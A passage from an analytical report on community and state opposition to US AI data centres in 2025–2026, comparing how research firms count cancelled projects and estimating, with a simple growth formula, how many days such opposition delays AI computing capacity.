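Concessions have sometimes worked. The plazas and noise walls on Interstate 696 let Michigan finish the road, and the Army ended most of the suburban anger about missiles by moving them. In December 2025, new conditions replaced Ireland's long pause on new data centres, which its electricity authorities had imposed for engineering reasons. Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) reports a forecast that data centres will use 31 per cent of Irish electricity by 2034, up from 23 per cent last year.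 Environmental groups are suing over the new rules.

Elsewhere, opponents rejected better terms. New Orleans preservationists kept fighting the riverfront expressway after engineers agreed to put it at ground level. In Tucson, Arizona, the developers of a data centre called Project Blue offered to pay for a pipeline to supply it with recycled water, but the city council unanimously rejected the project in August 2025. The developers then planned to build outside the city limits with a cooling system that would use hardly any water. In Box Elder County, Utah, Spotlight PA (2026) found conservative rural voters angry about a 40,000-acre project's tax breaks and its effects on the Great Salt Lake. Its backer, Kevin O'Leary, has promised air cooling and some solar and wind power.

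The Virginia survey suggests why one concession may not be enough. Nearly 80 per cent of both supporters and opponents said that all five listed factors, from the environment to AI development, had influenced them. A developer that solves the water problem still has to deal with noise, bills and distrust. President Trump persuaded technology companies to sign a pledge to pay for their own electricity, but Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* judged it too late to prevent higher bills.

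Even opponents who refuse every offer may have little effect on AI, since the developer can go elsewhere, as it did in Tucson. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), by the environmental scholar Holly Buck, warns that a moratorium would move the burdens to places with weaker protections. Taylor and Levin's answer depends on local fights producing national rules, and they note that Sanders's moratorium would end once Congress passed such rules. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* predicts the opposite, because lawmakers might come to see all AI regulation as left-wing environmentalism based on poor claims about water. In another essay, Masley calls the backlash a good chance to interest people in the risks of AI but doubts it will make AI safer unless they take an interest.

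Pennsylvania may soon provide a better test of whether the terms on which a data centre is built affect local opposition. Governor Josh Shapiro has offered developers faster permits, tax incentives and state help if they meet a set of standards, and in June the state House voted 134 to 68 for a bill that would write those standards into law. A month later, 74 per cent of the state's voters still opposed an AI data centre in their community, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). The poll was about data centres in general, though, and the state Senate had not acted on the standards, so most of those voters had not seen what a data centre built to meet them would be like.

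## What opposition to data centres has slowed so far

By October 2026, more than 300 American cities, towns and counties had paused or banned new data centres. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks construction site by site, checked the projects planned in those places and expected the restrictions to delay three of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three total about 2.3 gigawatts, while the firm expected developers to open 38 gigawatts in the United States in 2027 alone.

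Other firms report that opponents have stopped projects worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars this year. The firms measure different things, so their figures conflict less than they seem to.

### Pauses in cities and counties

Most local moratoria are temporary and give officials time to write rules, Aton reported in *Coming to a county near you* (2026). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. Aton thinks the largest companies find local politics harder than state politics because they have to lobby hundreds of governments.

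Many local governments acted before any developer had asked to build. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives several examples. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, paused construction for six months after developers approached towns nearby. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of concerns about its water supply.

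A council gives up little by banning data centres where nobody has proposed one, and the ban delays none that were about to open. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) looked at four Indiana counties with moratoria and found no data centres in any of them, and no plans beyond an early stage. Such bans may matter more later because they leave developers fewer places to build, an effect that counts of cancelled projects don't include.

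### New York, Oregon and Texas

On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul of New York imposed the first statewide moratorium, pausing state permits for new large data centres for up to a year while regulators write standards on power, water and environmental effects. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) noted that the biggest developers had not been choosing New York anyway. Maine's legislature passed a similar ban in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had lost its mill. By Knuhtsen and colleagues' count, developers were planning less than 5 megawatts in all of Maine.

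Oregon had already frozen data centre projects on state land. On 9 October it extended the freeze to air and water-discharge permits until 1 July 2027, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026).

Texas matters far more, because Barkin and colleagues expect it to provide close to 30 per cent of the capacity that American developers add in 2028. In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, called the state the "epicenter of AI development". By the following summer rural voters were angry and he was running for re-election. On 3 August he stopped new large data centres from connecting to the grid until the grid operator, ERCOT, had audited them. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until they had completed audits of their power and water use (Cobler, *Texas pauses environmental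 permit approval for data centers*, 2026). The September order also blocked on-site gas power, because the same regulator issues the air permits for it.

The freeze did not stop every permit. In October the consumer group Public Citizen found that the regulator had approved at least six stormwater permits after Abbott's order. Builders need these permits before they can clear and grade a large site. The regulator suspended them after the group complained, as Foxhall reported in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (2026). Some permits had gone through an automated filing system. The regulator eventually suspended 17 construction approvals, shut the system down and asked for applications on paper.

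Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had told voters that Abbott would lift the freeze as soon as the election was over. His office told the regulator on 13 November that ERCOT had finished gathering information, and by 16 November the regulator was issuing permits again. One of the first was for a 750-megawatt gas plant for a SpaceX data centre. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reported that ERCOT did not plan to publish its findings until 10 December.

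So the permit freeze in the most important state lasted eight weeks. Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. This second freeze could begin when she takes office on 19 January and last a little over four months, until the regular session ends on 31 May, or more than seven, until most new laws would take effect on 1 September. But developers have about nine weeks between the two freezes to collect permits, and hers would not affect permits already issued. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expect this late run of permits to make Democrats demand a stricter policy from her.

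In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship after campaigning for a statewide pause. Some leading House Democrats, including Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, have called for a national moratorium, which Senator Sanders had already proposed in a bill. Even in a Democratic Congress, the bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Trump has said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor".

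### What each firm counts

Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 American projects that community opposition stopped between July and September 2026, up from seven in the same months of 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts their combined value at $64 billion. Local governments formally refused seven of them and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives a total of $271 million for all projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024. That must be a mistake, probably for $271 billion, since the projects stopped in that one quarter were worth $64 billion.

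The news site Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts at least $260 billion of investment that developers cancelled that year after sustained local opposition, about half of it in the third quarter. Its third-quarter total is twice Relae's.

Data Center Watch, a project of the research company 10a Labs, counts delayed projects along with blocked ones. It counted 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Stan, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, 2026) and $68 billion worth in the second quarter (Uko, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, 2026). A $64 billion figure that it published in 2025, which is easy to confuse with Relae's, covered projects that opponents had blocked or delayed over about two years.

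| Firm | What it counts | Period | Result | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relae | Projects that opposition stopped | July–September 2026 | 16 projects, $64 billion | Climate services |
| Heatmap | Investment cancelled after local opposition | January–September 2026 | At least $260 billion | Data on local opposition to energy and data centre projects |
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed | January–June 2026 | About $198 billion | Reports on political risk |
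| SemiAnalysis | Planned capacity that local pauses will delay | As of October 2026 | 2.3 of 21 gigawatts | Construction forecasts for investors and technology companies |

Heatmap and Data Center Watch sell information about opposition, which is worth more if opposition is a serious threat. SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of a very large build-out and has loudly defended them in public, so it has a reason to play down the threat. These incentives don't make the figures wrong.

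Suppose a developer announces a one-gigawatt campus for $38 billion, with no customer, power supply or loan, and the county refuses to rezone the land. Relae and Heatmap would record a loss of $38 billion, while SemiAnalysis would record nothing because it never expected the campus to open. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, nearly all the well-known cancellations are of this kind, including a planned five-gigawatt "Data City" whose developer's website has little on it besides a contact button. In April, companies were asking ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, to connect more than 410 gigawatts of new demand, mostly data centres, to a grid whose record peak is about 85 gigawatts.

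The same problem led to a popular claim that half of the data centres due in 2026 would be late or cancelled. Sightline Climate, another research firm, estimated that builders had started only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due to open in the United States this year. Data centres take 12 to 18 months to build, so the rest would have needed "dramatic acceleration", according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that two large cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. SemiAnalysis expects American developers to add 21 gigawatts in 2026. Its forecasts for the large cloud companies' sites had changed by only about 1 per cent in the six months to June.

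SemiAnalysis's figure of 2.3 gigawatts is also not a measure of the total effect of opposition. It covers local moratoria but not the Texas freeze or a county's refusal of a single project, which is how opponents stopped seven of Relae's sixteen projects.

It is hard to tell from any of these counts whether opposition caused a project to stop. Fortune (2026) described a developer that withdrew a 250-megawatt project in North Carolina after months of petitions and protests about water, air and bills. The developer blamed changes in the zoning rules. Residents may have brought about those changes, or the developer may have cited them as a polite reason to leave.

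More data centres are being cancelled. Heatmap counted two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* puts the capacity cancelled in 2025 at 4.7 gigawatts or more. But proposals have also increased. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that American requests for large grid connections rose from over half a terawatt in December 2025 to over a terawatt by June, so the share of proposals that fail may not have risen much.

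Heatmap also finds that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local opposition this year. That is far above the 11 per cent in the Environmental Justice Atlas, probably in part because opposition to many of these projects starts before anyone has bought equipment. The share looks smaller by value. Heatmap estimates that roughly $1 trillion of investment now faces opposition, so the $260 billion would be about a fifth or a quarter of the total, depending on whether the trillion includes it.

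### Why most planned capacity escaped the pauses

SemiAnalysis estimated in September that 1.5 of roughly 20 gigawatts of capacity had been delayed, then raised the estimate to 2.3 of 21 gigawatts in October. Most of the remaining projects already had legal protection or did not need the affected approval until after the pause ended.

The legal protection is usually a vested right, which shields a developer from rules a government adopts after its project reaches a certain stage. In most states, a developer gets this right by obtaining a valid permit and then spending substantial money in reliance on it. In a few, including Texas and Washington, just filing an application can lock in the local rules in force that day. A council that adopts a moratorium in response to a project may therefore be too late to stop it.

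The other projects escaped because of their timing. Suppose a county adopts a six-month pause in August 2026, and a developer there plans to open a data centre in 2029 and will not apply for a building permit until summer 2027. The site counts as capacity inside a restricted area, but the pause does not affect the project unless the county extends it or uses the six months to write rules that the project cannot meet.

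### A campus that opponents did delay

Project Jupiter, Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is an example of a real delay. The site was to run entirely on two gas-fired power plants. In November 2025 the developers applied for a separate air permit for each plant, with an emissions limit just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388.

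In March 2026 the regulators postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developers' plans to change the application. Three days earlier the State Land Office had refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land. In April Oracle switched from turbines to cleaner fuel cells, but the fuel cells needed the same pipeline. In May federal regulators opened a full review and asked for a route that avoided state land, and the pipeline company said there was no workable one.

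The campus was publicly scheduled to open at the end of 2026, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect it to receive power in 2029. Opponents caused only part of the delay, since the developers chose a risky permit strategy and started late on the pipeline. The delay also depended on several agencies that could each withhold something the campus needed, much as sequential approvals held up reactors in the 1970s. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that opposition rarely stops a well-funded project of this size and more often adds months to each step.

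### What is already under way

Builders have started about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts of data centre capacity due in 2027 in the 20 states where developers plan to open the most that year. The Interstate programme was at almost the same point when the freeway revolts became strong, but it had a fixed length, so late opponents had few miles left to contest. Data centre construction has no planned end, so opponents who are too late for the 2027 projects can still contest those due in 2028. Barkin and colleagues expect American developers to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, most of which they have not begun to build.

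In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) are confident that the worldwide total for 2027 will exceed 50 gigawatts. Satellite images show 40 campuses, totalling over 24 gigawatts, in an advanced stage of construction. The investor Brad Gerstner expected a 2027 total closer to 25 gigawatts, which looks too low given the images, though finished buildings can still wait for power or chips.

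The outcome for 2028 depends more on state politics. Before the November elections, Barkin and colleagues studied 13 states that account for 70 per cent of the capacity expected to be added in 2028. If candidates who wanted a pause had won wherever they were running, the states they won would have held about 30 gigawatts of planned 2028 capacity. If the less restrictive candidates had won, the figure would have been 5.7 gigawatts. In either case, most of that capacity would probably still open, since a pause affects only projects that need a permit while it lasts.

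Barkin and colleagues worry much less about candidates who only want to impose conditions on data centres. A developer can pay for grid upgrades, redesign its cooling or publish its water use, and then build. In the terms used for freeways, those projects would be reshaped. They see a prolonged halt in Texas as the biggest risk to their forecast.

### From gigawatts to days

A shortfall in computing capacity can be converted into time. Suppose capacity grows g-fold a year and a share x of it is missing. The remaining capacity equals what developers would have had d years earlier without the shortfall, so g to the power of d equals 1/(1 − x). Taking natural logarithms (ln) gives:

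d = ln(1/(1 − x)) ÷ ln(g)

If capacity doubles every year and half of it is missing, for example, developers are exactly one year behind.

The 2.3 gigawatts delayed are about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts due in 2027. At the 2.6-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found, this amounts to a delay of about 24 days. If capacity grew fourfold a year, the delay would be about 16 days.

| Share of capacity missing | Delay at 2.6-fold growth | Delay at fourfold growth |
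|---|---|---|
| 6% | 24 days | 16 days |
| 15% | 62 days | 43 days |
| 25% | 110 days | 76 days |
| 50% | 265 days | 183 days |

The delay is probably shorter than 24 days, because the 38 gigawatts are only one year's additions and developers also have the capacity they built earlier. If capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, that year's additions make up about 62 per cent of the total at the end of it. Losing 6 per cent of the additions then cuts the total by a little under 4 per cent, which is a delay of about two weeks. If the lost capacity is measured against the 50 gigawatts due worldwide, the delay is about 11 days.

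A much larger estimate of the damage still gives a modest delay. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion a gigawatt, Heatmap's $260 billion would buy about 7 gigawatts. If developers had planned to open all of it in 2027, on top of the 38 gigawatts, and replaced none of it, the simple formula gives a delay of about two months. The lost capacity could be larger, because announced sums sometimes leave out the chips and many projects never disclose a sum. But even without opposition, many of those projects would have opened after 2027 or never.

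A long halt in Texas could have a similar effect. If half of the capacity due there in 2028 slipped into 2029, the country would add about 15 per cent less capacity in 2028 than expected. That is a delay of about two months by the simple formula, or five weeks after allowing for existing capacity.

These delays don't add up from year to year. If opponents block 6 per cent of capacity every year, developers stay about 24 days behind. To widen the gap, opponents would have to lower the growth rate. If they cut it from 2.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year, developers would be nearly five months behind after three years.

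The formula assumes that growth is steady, that lost sites are not replaced, and that the pace of AI development depends only on computing power. Better methods also drive progress, and they don't need a new building. The formula treats every gigawatt as equal, although delaying the campus where a company meant to train its next model would hurt that company much more than the average suggests. It also assumes that developers are short of sites, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips may become the main shortage in 2027 and 2028, and a developer waiting for chips loses little if its building is late.

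### Where the blocked capacity goes

If developers rebuild half of the blocked capacity elsewhere on time, the delay falls from 24 days to about 12. Relae and Heatmap count a project as lost even if its developer opens the same capacity in the next county, so their figures don't measure how often developers replace lost sites. SemiAnalysis's forecasts stayed stable while cancellations rose, which is equally consistent with developers replacing many of the lost sites and with most of the cancelled projects having been speculative from the start.

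Other towns can make moving harder by adopting pauses of their own, as Superior and Harpersville did because developers were looking at places nearby. Moving is also slow for a developer that has already bought land and equipment, which is why Oracle redesigned its New Mexico campus instead of leaving.

Developers can also avoid a utility's queue for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. SemiAnalysis expects on-site equipment to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. But Project Jupiter still lost years over its permits and pipeline, and on-site generators expose people living nearby to pollution.

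Moving abroad has limits too. Of the 50 gigawatts due worldwide in 2027, about 12 are outside the United States, so the rest of the world would have to double its additions to replace even a third of the American ones. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) notes that numerous jurisdictions abroad also have moratoria. Some companies want to avoid neighbours by building at sea or in orbit (Heatmap, *The People Who Want Data Centers … in Space!*, 2026), but no such site is likely to replace a lost campus in 2027.

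Technology companies argue that blocking data centres helps China. Cancelling a campus in Ohio does not give Chinese developers any more computing power, since American export controls still restrict the chips they can buy, but a delay can shorten the American lead. If that lead is the four to ten months by which the best open-weight models trail closed ones, a delay of 24 days would use up between a twelfth and a fifth of it. This comparison is rough, because a month of computing growth is not the same as a month of progress in models. A halt that slowed American developers by half a year would give Chinese companies a good chance of catching up.

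A shortage of computing power may also push developers towards methods that need less of it. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules, at a cost of about $5.6 million for the final run. That figure leaves out earlier research, and nobody knows whether DeepSeek would have found the same savings with more chips. Developers without a shortage have also been cutting costs quickly, and savings found during a shortage are just as useful to companies with plenty of computing power. Efficiency gains therefore offset a moratorium only to the extent that the shortage leads to ideas developers would not have had anyway.

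### Overhang

Overhang is progress that builds up during a pause and that developers realise quickly once the pause ends. Its size depends on what people keep accumulating during the pause. If a law stopped new training runs for six months while data centre construction continued, and computing power grew 2.6-fold a year, developers would end the pause with 1.6 times the computing power they had at the start. They could go straight to the model they would have been training by then without the pause, and would have lost mainly the lessons from the models in between.

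A moratorium on buildings should produce less overhang, because it holds back the computing power itself. Some overhang would still build up if chip factories kept working. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was short of finished buildings to plug chips into and no longer short of chips. A company with chips in a warehouse can install them soon after a freeze ends. In Texas, developers could keep designing campuses and ordering turbines during the eight weeks without permits, so they have probably lost less than eight weeks.

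Nobody has stopped frontier training for long enough to measure the effect directly. The closest precedent among the halted projects is the eighteen months after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, when reactor licensing almost stopped but utilities kept ordering reactors at a record rate. The backlog of orders did not lead to a burst of new power stations, because each plant still took most of a decade to build. An AI developer with chips already installed needs only months to train a model. Developers could therefore probably use any progress that accumulated during a pause on training much faster than utilities could build the reactors they had ordered.
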